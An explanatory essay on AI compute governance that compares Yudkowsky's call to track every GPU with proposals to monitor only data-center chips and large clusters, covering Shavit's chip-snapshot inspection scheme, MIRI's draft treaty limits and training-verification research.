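# Monitoring Data-Center AI Compute Instead of Tracking Every GPU

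## Background: gaming cards, data-center chips and the proposals of spring 2023

Compute governance is the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware it runs on. "Compute" means computing power. A developer of a large AI system also needs data and algorithms, but people can copy those and send them anywhere. A chip is a physical object that sits in one place, and while one user runs it at full capacity, nobody else can use it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, credit Tim Hwang with one of the first discussions, in 2018, of what these differences could mean for policy.

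People who want governments to make use of this property disagree about how much hardware a government should watch. The broadest demand comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who led research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. In his TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), he wrote, "Track all GPUs sold." A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a kind of chip found in both gaming computers and AI data centers. Taken literally, his demand means universal tracking, a record of the sale or ownership of every GPU, including consumer cards. The narrower alternative is data-center-scale monitoring, in which governments would oversee the chips made for AI data centers, the large facilities that house those chips, and the companies that rent them out, but not home computers.

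### What a GPU does, and why AI uses it

Engineers developed the GPU to draw pictures. To display one frame of a video game, a computer has to calculate the color of millions of pixels, and it can calculate each one mostly independently of the others. A GPU therefore has thousands of small arithmetic circuits that work at the same time. The central processor of an ordinary computer has a few fast, versatile cores and would do the same job much more slowly.

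Neural networks, the technology behind most current AI, need the same kind of arithmetic. A neural network is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called weights. To produce an answer, the computer turns the input (a sentence, say) into numbers, multiplies them by the weights, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer. Nearly all of this is multiplication of large tables of numbers, and a GPU can compute thousands of entries in the resulting table at once. Sastry and colleagues trace the start of the deep-learning era, around 2010 to 2012, to the first use of GPUs for training AI systems. Those early researchers used ordinary gaming cards. Alex Krizhevsky and two colleagues trained the best-known image-recognition network of 2012 on two of them.

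Manufacturers have since built separate products for the data center. The definition that matters most for the dispute over tracking comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) by Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard. Shavit uses "ML chips" (for machine learning) to mean specialized accelerators that can exchange data with one another at high speed, such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100, AMD's MI250 and Google's TPU (tensor processing unit). He distinguishes them from consumer GPUs such as the NVIDIA RTX 4090, a gaming card with lower interconnect bandwidth, which is the amount of data per second that one chip can pass to another. Under this definition, a consumer card can be very fast at arithmetic and still not count as an ML chip. Sastry and colleagues define "AI chips" a little differently, as high-end, data-center-grade chips aimed at AI uses, but the two definitions cover much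 the same hardware.

NVIDIA calls both its gaming cards and its AI chips GPUs, as Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how many AI chips exist, points out. Epoch leaves gaming GPUs out of its count but acknowledges that some AI practitioners use them. Google's TPU, meanwhile, is an AI chip but not a GPU. A law that followed the TIME sentence literally would therefore cover gaming cards and miss one of the main alternatives to NVIDIA's data-center chips. Yudkowsky can hardly have meant to exempt Google, so it seems fair to read "GPUs" as a loose word for the hardware that AI uses, though it is harder to say whether he meant to include gaming cards.

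### Clusters, training and the counting of operations

Links between chips matter because of how developers train large models. Training sets a model's weights. The computer runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output, calculates which way to move each weight to reduce that error, and shifts all the weights slightly. This is one gradient update. According to Shavit, a large training run consists of thousands or millions of these updates, computed on hundreds or thousands of accelerators over weeks or months. Each chip processes some of the examples, or holds only part of the weights because the whole model does not fit in its memory. Either way, the chips have to exchange results repeatedly, and slow links leave expensive hardware idle.

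A cluster is a set of chips networked so that they can work on one job. Sastry and colleagues use the word for any amount of compute that can be treated as a single system, even if its parts are far apart, but they note that AI clusters are usually housed in large data centers to reduce communication overhead. In Wiblin and Harris's interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (2023), Heim, a computer engineer who was then a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, said that operators want the chips as close together as possible because cables can only be so long. A frontier training run, one of the largest of its time, therefore tends to happen in a conspicuous building.

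Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, doesn't change the weights, and the chips exchange far less data than in training. A small model may fit on one card. Shavit concedes that once somebody has trained a large model, others can copy its weights without detection and run it on consumer GPUs. People can also train small models, or adjust existing ones, on a handful of such cards. He accepts both as limits of his scheme, which is about who creates the most powerful models. Inference can still require a great deal of hardware when a company runs many copies of a model at once to serve a popular chatbot.

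Two similar abbreviations cause trouble here, and Heim complained in the interview of newspapers that used them loosely. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, for instance one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, is the speed at which hardware performs such operations. A training run has a size in FLOP; a chip or a cluster has a speed in FLOP/s. Speed multiplied by time gives the total:

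FLOP performed = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × seconds × share of that speed actually achieved

If a chip performs 10^15 operations per second (a round number chosen for illustration), a thousand of them running at full speed for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. One chip would need about 82 years to do the same. Real clusters perform fewer operations because their chips spend part of the time waiting for data.

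This calculation lets a regulator who knows how many chips a company has, and for how long it has had them, work out the most training the company could have done. Heim cites this as one of the main attractions of using compute for oversight. The calculation also explains why a compute threshold, the amount above which a rule applies, can be set either in FLOP for a training run or in FLOP/s for a cluster. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so a threshold in FLOP/s means little unless it also specifies the number format. Heim mentions that formats range from 64 bits down to 8 and that AI developers have been moving toward the shorter ones.

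### From the drawing board to the customer

A chip passes through several companies before anyone trains a model on it. A firm such as NVIDIA designs the chip and sends the design to a fabrication plant, or fab, such as those of the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The fab makes the chips on silicon wafers, using machines from suppliers such as the Dutch firm ASML. TSMC or another contractor then turns the wafers into finished chips, a step called packaging, and returns them to the design firm to sell. Gaming cards reach households through shops and computer makers. Data-center chips go into facilities with heavy power and cooling, which in most cases, according to Heim, belong to large cloud providers, companies that rent out computing power over the internet. A cloud customer may use thousands of chips without owning one. Heim observed in 2023 that most AI laboratories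 either were cloud providers or had a partnership with one. Sales records alone would therefore identify the cloud provider but not its customers. Nobody was systematically keeping such records in June 2023, when Wiblin and Harris described AI chips as readily available and untracked.

### The order of events

Governments had begun to treat high-end chips as a separate class before the proposals of 2023. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce introduced export controls that denied China high-performance chips. According to Shavit, the controls were not specific to machine learning, though they were partly motivated by a fear that the chips would help China build weapons or abuse human rights. They applied to chips above a capability threshold, which a later proposal for tracking chips borrowed.

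In his paper of 20 March 2023, Shavit works out how a government, or a group of governments, could check that nobody was using large numbers of ML chips to break agreed rules on training. He states in the abstract that the system would not curtail the use of consumer devices. He also refers to "concurrent work" by Sastry and others on compute as a means of governance, evidently an early version of the paper that Sastry and colleagues published in February 2024.

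The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its requests to policymakers included "oversight and tracking" of highly capable AI systems and of "large pools of computational capability". The letter is dated 22 March but seems to have been released publicly a week later. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, gives 29 March as the date he co-signed, and Yudkowsky wrote that day that the letter had been "published today". According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the letter was under embargo and somebody shared it on social media too early, which probably explains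 the two dates. The FAQs also describe the pause as addressed to "a very small pool of actors", which fits a concern with large pools of compute rather than gaming cards.

TIME published Yudkowsky's article online on the evening of 29 March. He wrote it in response to the letter, which he thought was better than nothing but far too weak. His list of demands includes an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, the closure of large GPU clusters and international agreements to stop the work from moving abroad. He then writes "Track all GPUs sold" and, directly afterward, says that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, the passage that made the article notorious. He does not explain how the tracking would work or whether it would cover GPUs in people's homes.

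More proposals followed within weeks. On 6 April the Future of Life Institute released an interview, *Lennart Heim on Compute Governance* (2023), with segments on monitoring compute and on restricting it. On 17 April Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and sat on the board of the AI company Anthropic, published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023) as his own opinion. His third idea was to track chips above a capability threshold, "e.g. the one used for the October 2022 export controls", and to require a license for bringing large numbers of them together. He added that none of the twelve ideas was original to him.

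The narrow proposal appeared in Shavit's paper nine days before the universal one appeared in TIME, and the distinction it rests on was already part of US export law. Shavit's paper therefore could not have been a response to the TIME article, and the work by Sastry and colleagues is unlikely to have begun as one, since it was under way by then. "Narrowing" fairly describes which version researchers and governments took up, but not how the narrow proposal originated.

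No known text from 2023 argues explicitly against Yudkowsky's sentence, though someone writing later that year may have had it in mind. Muehlhauser comes close. He mentions "a recent TIME op-ed", plainly Yudkowsky's, but only to say that he is more agnostic than Yudkowsky about how likely the danger is, what form it would take and how tractable it is. He does not discuss tracking GPUs when he mentions the op-ed. Heim told Wiblin in June that with advanced AI systems "we're not talking about your GPU at home". This would be a good answer to the TIME sentence, but Heim was explaining why data centers matter and did not mention the article there.

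Other readers focused on the proposed airstrikes. The trade publication DatacenterDynamics reported the demand for GPU tracking alongside the rest but did not examine it. Members of the Effective Altruism Forum who discussed *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* argued mainly about the risk of war with a nuclear power and about whether such an alarming article would persuade people or put them off. One commenter wanted "good hardware regulation policy proposals" that could reliably pause progress, and another mentioned limits on total computing power for training, but neither asked whether a government would need to know about gaming cards.

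## The case for tracking every GPU

Yudkowsky wants governments to track GPUs as part of a plan to stop frontier AI development everywhere for decades. He wants them to close large clusters and ban large training runs under international agreements. He also wants them to cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, and to lower the cap over the years "to compensate for more efficient training algorithms". Governments and militaries would get no exemption. He thinks making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years, about half the time since AI research began, so the restrictions might have to last at least that long.

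The four words on tracking don't specify who would keep the records, what happens when an owner resells a card, or whether governments would have to look for GPUs that people already own. Yudkowsky repeated the demand in a TED talk that spring. According to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he admitted that he had no realistic plan, then asked for "tracking all GPU sales, monitoring all the datacenters" and called the whole proposal his "best bad take". He probably meant the tracking to reach beyond the data centers, because he lists sales and data centers separately.

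### From one fatal violation to a register of gaming cards

The TIME article gives no reason for tracking every GPU rather than only the chips in large clusters. It does contain some of the premises for an argument, which a reader could complete like this:

1. If anyone, anywhere, builds a superhuman AI with present methods, everyone dies. (Yudkowsky says this in the article.)
2. A monitor therefore has to put an upper limit on the computing power available to any violator, and so has to account for all the hardware that could do the job. (Reconstruction.)
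3. Training algorithms improve, so the ceiling has to fall, and in time it reaches hardware that is harmless today. (The falling ceiling is in the article, but its arrival at household hardware is reconstruction.)
4. Governments will struggle to find chips that people bought without leaving a record, so the recording has to begin before the chips are dangerous. (Reconstruction.)
5. Governments should therefore record every GPU sale now.

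The argument above allows no evasion, whereas most regulation can tolerate some. A tax authority, for example, can miss a small share of income and still fund public services. Later work from Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI, is just as strict. In November 2025, its technical governance team published a draft treaty, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and the team writes that a breakout "by anyone, anywhere, cannot be allowed to happen even once".

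The same text supports the second step, that counting chips limits what a company could have trained only if the regulator knows about all of them. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, so governments would still need to look for old AI chips even if new ones will soon make up most of the world's computing power. Ten thousand hidden chips can do the same amount of training whether the monitored stock is one million or ten million. The team applies this argument only to AI chips, but it would also cover gaming cards if they became useful for a forbidden training run.

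How soon that might happen depends on how fast algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed to train a model of a given ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 H100s to train today would take about 11,000 in two years and about 400 in five. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft treaty rates an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. If the trend continued, one home computer could train that model about twelve years from now, or sooner if home computers got faster. This estimate is crude. It ignores memory, among other things, and the historical trend may not continue. Still, it would have to be badly wrong for the wait to be the thirty years that Yudkowsky has in mind.

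Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) also proposes a falling ceiling on computation, which an international agency may lower if better algorithms make that necessary. The agency relies on usage reports from the hardware itself and on export controls for high-end equipment. A falling ceiling therefore doesn't require universal tracking at the outset, and it creates pressure toward such tracking only if the ceiling falls far enough.

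The fourth step is the weakest. Scher and colleagues say an AI chip is useful for only a few years. Gaming cards may last longer, but few of those sold in 2023 are likely to be running in 2035, so a register opened a few years before household hardware became dangerous would cover most of the cards that mattered. A supporter of universal tracking could reply that nobody will know when those few years have begun, because progress comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer architecture behind current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at the usual rate. This is a fair argument for opening a register early as insurance, but it doesn't show that the world needs one immediately.

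The argument also implies that tracking every GPU would not be enough. If algorithms keep improving without limit, the ceiling will eventually reach the ordinary processors in laptops and phones, and a complete list of GPUs will no longer cover all the usable hardware. Even for GPUs, a sales record identifies only the first buyer, not who has the card five years later. Anyone who accepts the first three steps therefore needs either much more surveillance than the TIME sentence proposes or some way to stop the algorithms from improving, which is the option MIRI has chosen.

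### What Yudkowsky and MIRI ask for now

In their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, suggest a hardware limit of eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. In the book's online supplement, they respond to an imagined objection that this would control how many advanced AI chips individuals can own. They agree that it would, and add that they also want a ban on research. Nine H100s would cost at least $270,000, so few people would run into the limit. Some of those people couldn't finish interesting projects if the limit were too low, but Yudkowsky and Soares believe everyone would die if it were too high. They see no point in trying to find out exactly where the danger begins.

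Elsewhere in the supplement, *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that states could identify and monitor all the relevant facilities "with minimal impact on consumer hardware", because AI chips are specialized and training a leading model takes a very large number of them. The entry says AI chips are typically tens to thousands of times better at AI work than consumer CPUs (central processors). This somewhat overstates the gap between AI chips and household equipment, because a gamer who wanted to train a model would use the graphics card. MIRI's own later figure of 3 to 10 times is more useful here.

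MIRI's governance team took longer to settle on a number. Its May 2025 research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, discusses controls on specialized chips but lists "What compute needs to be monitored after a Halt is initiated?" among its open questions. The November draft treaty sets a limit of 16 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of a single NVIDIA H100, 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A "covered chip cluster" is any set of AI chips that together exceed either the speed of 16 H100s (15,824 trillion operations per second) or their combined memory (1,280 gigabytes). Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, fast links connect them, or their owner has networked them to work on one job. An earlier version on the book's website, *Article II*, set the limit by speed alone. The team added memory to make it harder to spread an illegal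 training run over many small sets of chips.

Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to bring every covered cluster into a declared facility open to inspectors, and would then send the treaty's technical body an updated register every 90 days. Smaller sets of chips could stay where they are. Scher and colleagues ask governments only to make "reasonable efforts" to notice when someone is buying enough chips to build a new cluster. They considered requiring formal registration of every loose H100-class chip but left it out, because they expect few such chips to remain unaccounted for and hope that whistleblowers will report new clusters. They doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary computers and write that it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so".

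By MIRI's ratio, 16 H100s equal roughly 50 to 160 consumer machines. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so 54 of them in one room would cross the memory limit. No household has that many, but a large gaming café or a retailer's stockroom might.

Whether the café would be breaking the treaty depends on a definition that the team has not finished. The draft defines "AI chips" to include GPUs, and the term may also include hardware that was not designed for AI but works well for it. Another article forbids the sale or transfer of AI chips unless the technical body has authorized and tracked it, with a presumption of approval inside member countries. Together, these provisions come close to "Track all GPUs sold", which the team evidently does not want. In its commentary, the team says AI chips can be recognized by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialized circuits, which would exclude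 most gaming cards, and mentions monitoring only sales above one H100-equivalent. It leaves the exact definition to an annex that nobody has written. A government that adopted the current wording without the commentary would have the legal basis for universal tracking.

Yudkowsky may also have exempted gaming cards in a podcast interview with Ezra Klein. One listener recalled online that Yudkowsky had said people could keep their normal gaming GPUs. The listener wasn't certain, so this is weak evidence, but it fits what Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in the supplement.

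Taken literally, the TIME sentence no longer describes what this camp wants. Yudkowsky, Soares and the MIRI team now direct their controls at specialized chips and the places that hold them, as advocates of data-center-scale monitoring do, and all of them want to leave ordinary household computers alone. It is hard to tell whether Yudkowsky changed his mind or only spelled out what he had meant in 2023. The plan as a whole has not become milder. Scher and colleagues say that if algorithms kept improving at the present rate, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous and watching data centers would not be enough. To prevent this, they would ban the research that improves the algorithms and enforce the ban partly by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, far fewer than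 own a gaming card. Their plan would therefore put this small group under close surveillance, whereas universal tracking would have put every GPU buyer under light surveillance.

### Why the limit is still so low

The US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to report clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. That threshold is some 6,300 times the limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, which would forbid anyone to keep a cluster of more than 16 H100s outside an inspected facility. A reporting rule can concentrate on the largest projects of its day, but a prohibition has to work against people who deliberately keep their clusters small.

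Scher and colleagues derive their number mainly from training time. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, somewhat less than the 3 × 10^24 that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and would require approval for runs above 10^22. Sixteen H100s working on 8-bit numbers at half their theoretical speed would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. A person with an undeclared set of chips could therefore break the approval rule fairly easily but would have to wait unusually long to complete a banned run. If the limit were 1,600 chips, the banned run would take about a week.

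Lower limits are harder to enforce because smaller clusters are harder to find. The team expects to locate data centers with 100,000 chips easily and those with 10,000 probably without much trouble. It is unsure about 1,000, and thinks the search may become quite difficult below 100. It calls even 16 "likely to be challenging", and chose that limit partly because lower ones looked increasingly hard to enforce. Owners could also pool their chips. If two dozen hidden sets of 16 were linked efficiently, they could finish a banned run in a month. The treaty would count the linked sets as one illegal cluster, but inspectors would still have to find it.

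A critic might find the limit excessive. The 2023 order also required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and on the same assumptions 16 H100s would need about 200 years to complete one. Companies have already trained models on that scale without catastrophe, so the critic sees little danger in so small a cluster. MIRI's answer depends on its other beliefs. It says that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, that many models above its ceiling already exist, and that a threshold that is safe with 2025 algorithms may not be safe with later ones. It chose the ceiling partly to leave "breathing room" for such improvements. Someone who thinks a mistake would kill everyone will give up a lot for this margin, but someone who thinks the danger is smaller, or that people would notice it in time, has little reason to set the limit so far below the frontier.

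The team presents its numbers as guesses and suggests the limit might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could lower the limit immediately for thirty days if waiting would create a security risk, after which the United States and China would both have to agree. The draft thus keeps the TIME article's idea of a limit that falls over time, and household computers would stay exempt only while the ban on research held.

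## The case for watching only data-center chips and large clusters

Shavit and Muehlhauser would also leave household computers alone, but their reasons do not depend on a ban on research. Both expect most AI development to continue, and they want governments to be able to see the part that could be dangerous. Shavit compares the problem to nuclear inspection. The same types of centrifuge can produce uranium for a power station or a bomb, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks what countries do with theirs. Similarly, a company that trains a useful model and a criminal who trains a harmful one need the same data-center hardware and differ at most in their code and data.

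If most large training runs are legal, inspectors have to find out what the chips computed, and a government could hardly check every GPU in the world that closely. Yudkowsky's plan avoids this difficulty by making all large training runs illegal, so inspectors would only have to find the big clusters and make sure they are off.

### Three reasons for a narrower scope

One technical reason is that, according to Shavit, specialized data-center accelerators are "today effectively necessary" for the largest training runs, unless the developer accepts "a large efficiency penalty". Muehlhauser similarly assumes that large masses of chips must be brought together "to cost-effectively train frontier models". Both claims are about cost, so they leave open the possibility that gaming cards could do the work.

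Shavit also thinks governments could keep count of data-center chips, because the supply chain is "highly concentrated" and officials could follow each chip from a few starting points. Muehlhauser says in a footnote that US controls on chipmaking equipment "help to preserve a unified supply chain", to which governments could later attach other safeguards, but he doesn't make Shavit's argument for tracking.

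Only Shavit gives an ethical reason. To enforce rules on small-scale AI through hardware, governments would have to police what citizens do on their own computers, which he calls "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". He counts his system's inability to stop small-scale training as an advantage, because an authoritarian government could not misuse it for that purpose. Data-center chips, by contrast, mostly belong to organizations that can report a transfer and receive an inspector. Muehlhauser does not mention home computers. He does say that the US generally over-regulates, but the capability threshold is what keeps the scope of his proposal narrow.

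If people learned to train dangerous models on gaming cards, the technical case for ignoring those cards would fail, but the ethical objection to policing homes would be as strong as before. Shavit partly anticipates this, suggesting that governments might then search for the buildings housing the cards, or regulate the high-capacity switches that so many slow cards would need. He also mentions fitting consumer chips with a monitoring processor, which is hard to reconcile with his ethical objection unless he means only cards gathered in a data center.

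### Muehlhauser's tracking and licensing

Muehlhauser proposes tracking chips above a threshold and licensing large clusters of them, which is a simpler scheme than Shavit's. He would also require a separate license to develop a frontier model. He thinks the other rules depend on tracking, because without it a developer could evade them "via the use of undeclared compute".

Other items on his list would give the government ways to act on what it learned. Security features on cutting-edge chips could help verify compliance, limit the links between chips or shut the chips down remotely. He thinks updates to firmware, the built-in software that controls a piece of hardware, could add such functions to chips already in use, although features in the silicon itself would be harder to tamper with. He would also like large clusters to have a power cutoff switch with no network connection, which to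 his knowledge most data centers lack.

He does not say how large a cluster would need a license or how anyone would check what a licensed cluster was doing. He writes that experts had begun to draft details for most of his ideas but that none was ready for immediate use, and that he did not intend the post to convince anyone. A license lets a government refuse a cluster before anyone builds it, whereas Shavit's inspections would detect a forbidden training run during the run or shortly after it. A government could use both, and could require owners to accept inspections as a condition of the license.

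### How Shavit's scheme works

Shavit designed his scheme to work against a chip owner who wants to break the rules secretly and may have help from a government's hackers. During the training of a large model, each chip holds a slice of the weights in its memory and updates it after every step. The scheme starts with the firmware, which would briefly freeze the chip at random moments and copy this slice to storage that the owner controls.

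The firmware would also compute a hash of the copy. A hash is a short string that anyone can calculate from a file. It does not reveal the file's contents, and in practice nobody can find a second file with the same hash. The chip would keep the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sign it and send it to a server that the inspectors trust. The firmware has to copy the weights at random times because an owner who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each copy. In Shavit's calculations, a chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average.

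A snapshot identifies the training run that produced it. A slice contains millions or billions of numbers, so two different runs will practically never produce the same one. Chips would have to accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, so that owners could not remove the logging. Shavit points out that NVIDIA used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its GPUs. That limit applied to a gaming card, the RTX 3060, so logging on consumer cards does not look technically impossible either.

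An inspector can't learn much from a fingerprint without a record to match it, so the owner would have to keep a training transcript for each model, containing the settings of the run, the training data in the order it was used, and complete copies of the weights from various points during training. The owner would give the inspectors only hashes of these files. When the inspectors wanted to check something, the owner would load the real files onto a small cluster that both sides trusted, with no outside connection. The cluster would confirm that the files matched the hashes, repeat part of the training, and report only whether the transcript had passed. The inspectors could also use it to test whether the run had obeyed rules, such as a limit on total computation, a ban on certain training data (code for cyberattacks, for example), or a maximum score on a test of a dangerous skill.

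Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips, either at the data center or at a neutral site. They would check each chip's serial number to make sure the owner had not secretly sold the chip. They would also read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. Shavit accepts that somebody with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security features, but most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide.

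None of this would help if the owner kept another thousand chips in an undeclared building. An international consortium would therefore maintain a directory of who owns each chip. Its monitors would count chips at the fabs and follow them through packaging to the buyer. If any disappeared, the last holder would be responsible. Owners would report resales and losses, and the random inspections would test whether the directory was still accurate. Shavit would exempt individuals who buy data-center chips, as long as they held only a small fraction of the total.

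### How many chips inspectors would have to check

Inspectors need to find only one chip that worked on a forbidden run and saved a snapshot of it. Shavit calculates the size of the sample as

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / aTC)(1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × Tm / T

where

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period;
- p is the probability of detection that the inspectors want;
- H is the size of the training run, in FLOP;
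- a is the most FLOP that one chip can perform in a day;
- C is the number of chips in the stock from which the inspectors draw their sample;
- T is the length of the run in days;
- Tm is the length of the monitoring period in days, and so the longest that a finished run should go unnoticed;
- f is the average number of snapshots that a chip saves per day.

The formula comes from the probability that inspectors miss the run in every sample. To perform H operations in T days, the owner needs at least H/aT chips, which are a fraction H/aTC of the stock. The probability that one of these chips has saved at least one snapshot during a monitoring period is 1 − e^(−f·Tm), or 95% with a snapshot every ten days and a period of 30 days. Multiplying this probability by the fraction gives x, the probability that a randomly chosen chip will expose the run. The probability that no chip in a sample of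 s exposes it is (1 − x)^s. A run of T days spans T/Tm periods, so the probability that inspectors miss it in every sample is (1 − x)^(sT/Tm). They want this to be at most 1 − p, and solving for s gives the formula.

Shavit applies it to a run of about 10^25 FLOP. He imagines 10 million data-center chips worldwide, each capable of 3 × 10^15 FLOP per second, or three times the speed of an H100. Inspectors would need to check about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching the run, anywhere in the world, within 30 days of its end. He assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so the job would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

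When x is small, log(1 − x) is almost exactly −x, and the formula reduces to

inspections per year ≈ 365 × [−log(1 − p)] × aC / [H × (1 − e^(−f·Tm))]

The approximation gives about 229,000 for exactly 10^25 FLOP. Shavit's slightly higher figure comes from 9.9 × 10^24, his projection for a larger version of Chinchilla, the 2022 language model in his title. The approximation doesn't depend on the length of the run, and he shows separately that owners could gain little by changing the length. An owner who used fewer chips for up to a hundred times as long would reduce the probability of detection by less than 5%, because inspectors would have more chances to find the run. Using more chips for a shorter time would make detection more likely.

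Shavit's comparison with the IAEA somewhat understates the staff his scheme needs. A snapshot from the first H operations doesn't prove a violation, since the owner could have stopped there, so the promised 90% applies only to runs that reach twice the limit. He notes that inspectors can correct for this by halving H, but that doubles the number of inspections. To catch runs that total 10^25 FLOP, the agency would need about 460 inspectors, which is still small for an international organization.

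He also gives figures for stocks of H100s, with the same 30 days and 90%:

| Training run | Size in FLOP | Inspections a year, 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 243 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla, 280 billion weights (projected) | 9.9 × 10^24 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla, 1 trillion weights (projected) | 1.27 × 10^26 | – | 60 | 6,020 |

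These numbers match the approximation rather than the exact formula, so those for the smallest stock are a little too high. For GPT-3 and 1,000 chips, the exact formula gives about 229 inspections if the run lasts 30 days, compared with his 243. The difference disappears for larger stocks. The largest run has no entry for 1,000 chips because that many chips could not finish it within a year.

The stock of chips has grown since 2023. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, twice the number in Shavit's example. If all of them had the speed Shavit assumed, catching a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 470 inspectors, before any correction for the halved limit. But the largest runs have grown too, and 47 inspectors would be enough to catch a run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which the 2023 executive order required a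 report.

By the same arithmetic, including consumer cards would require many more inspections, because the number rises in proportion to aC, the total computing power of the stock. If governments enlarged the pool a hundredfold, to a billion devices as fast as the chips in Shavit's example, detecting the same run would take about 23 million inspections a year and 23,000 inspectors. This estimate is too high because consumer cards are slower, and a run on slower cards has to occupy more of them, which makes it easier to find. If the added cards had a tenth of the speed and inspectors sampled them separately, the work would grow about elevenfold. Access would probably be the greater obstacle, since Shavit's figure of 1,000 chips per inspector assumes that somebody can bring many chips to one place, and gaming cards are scattered among private homes.

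This is an argument against inspecting gaming cards, but Yudkowsky asked only for governments to track their sale. A sales register would cost far less than 23,000 inspectors. It would also be much less useful, because Shavit relies on inspections to find out what owners have done with their chips.

### Proving that a transcript is authentic

These calculations concern the chance of finding a snapshot from a forbidden run. To prove what the run was, inspectors also need its true transcript, and in 2023 nobody knew how to verify that the transcript an owner handed over was true.

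Inspectors can't just repeat the whole run, because this would take as much computation as the original and the owner would not want to reveal the data. The result might not match anyway, because small hardware-level differences accumulate until two runs of the same program diverge. Most seriously, the owner might invent a false transcript that leads to the right weights. In a crude attempt, the owner could claim that no training had happened yet and that the weights in the snapshot were the random numbers from which training starts, or could present one long run as a series of short ones, each beginning where the last ended.

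Shavit builds on Proof-of-Learning, a method that Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 for settling disputes over who had trained a model. The trainer saves copies of the weights at intervals. An inspector repeats the training between some consecutive copies and accepts the result if it is close enough to the saved weights. Other researchers soon found ways to fool this test. Shavit's problem is harder because Jia's method was designed to catch cheats who never did the training. A company hiding a forbidden run has a real training record to alter, and it may be willing to use more computation on the forgery than on the run itself.

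Shavit defines the requirements for a solution, which he calls Proof-of-Training-Transcript. A protocol is "J-efficient" if the check takes no more than J time, and "F-hard" if no forgery method that takes less than F time can reliably produce a false transcript that passes. A useful protocol would have a small J and a very large F. He does not provide a protocol that meets these requirements, and he thinks that "there may be a long way to go".

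He does suggest ways to make forgery harder. Owners could be required to generate the starting weights from a short, known seed, which would stop them from passing off partly trained weights as untrained ones. The firmware could also record a hash of the planned settings and data before training begins. Because the owner doesn't yet know which weights the chip will save, they cannot work backward from those weights to a false plan. This defense is difficult to extend to online reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own training data during training. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does.

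### Verification research since 2023

Researchers have made the clearest progress on reproducing a calculation exactly. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out how several generations of NVIDIA chips round numbers and in what order they add them. An ordinary processor can use this information to reproduce a GPU's matrix multiplications exactly, and the company training the model does not have to slow down or change its work. Matrix multiplication makes up most, but not all, of what a GPU does in training.

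*OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a complete training run in which every operation is reproducible to the last bit. The developers published the training data, a hash for each step and copies of the weights at every hundredth step, and anyone can rerun a step on commodity hardware, including consumer NVIDIA cards. The main calculations ran several times slower than in a standard setup. The model is also tiny by current standards, with about a billion weights. It was trained on roughly a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, so the run was thousands of times smaller than the one in Shavit's example. Because the developers published everything, they did not have to solve the problem of confidentiality.

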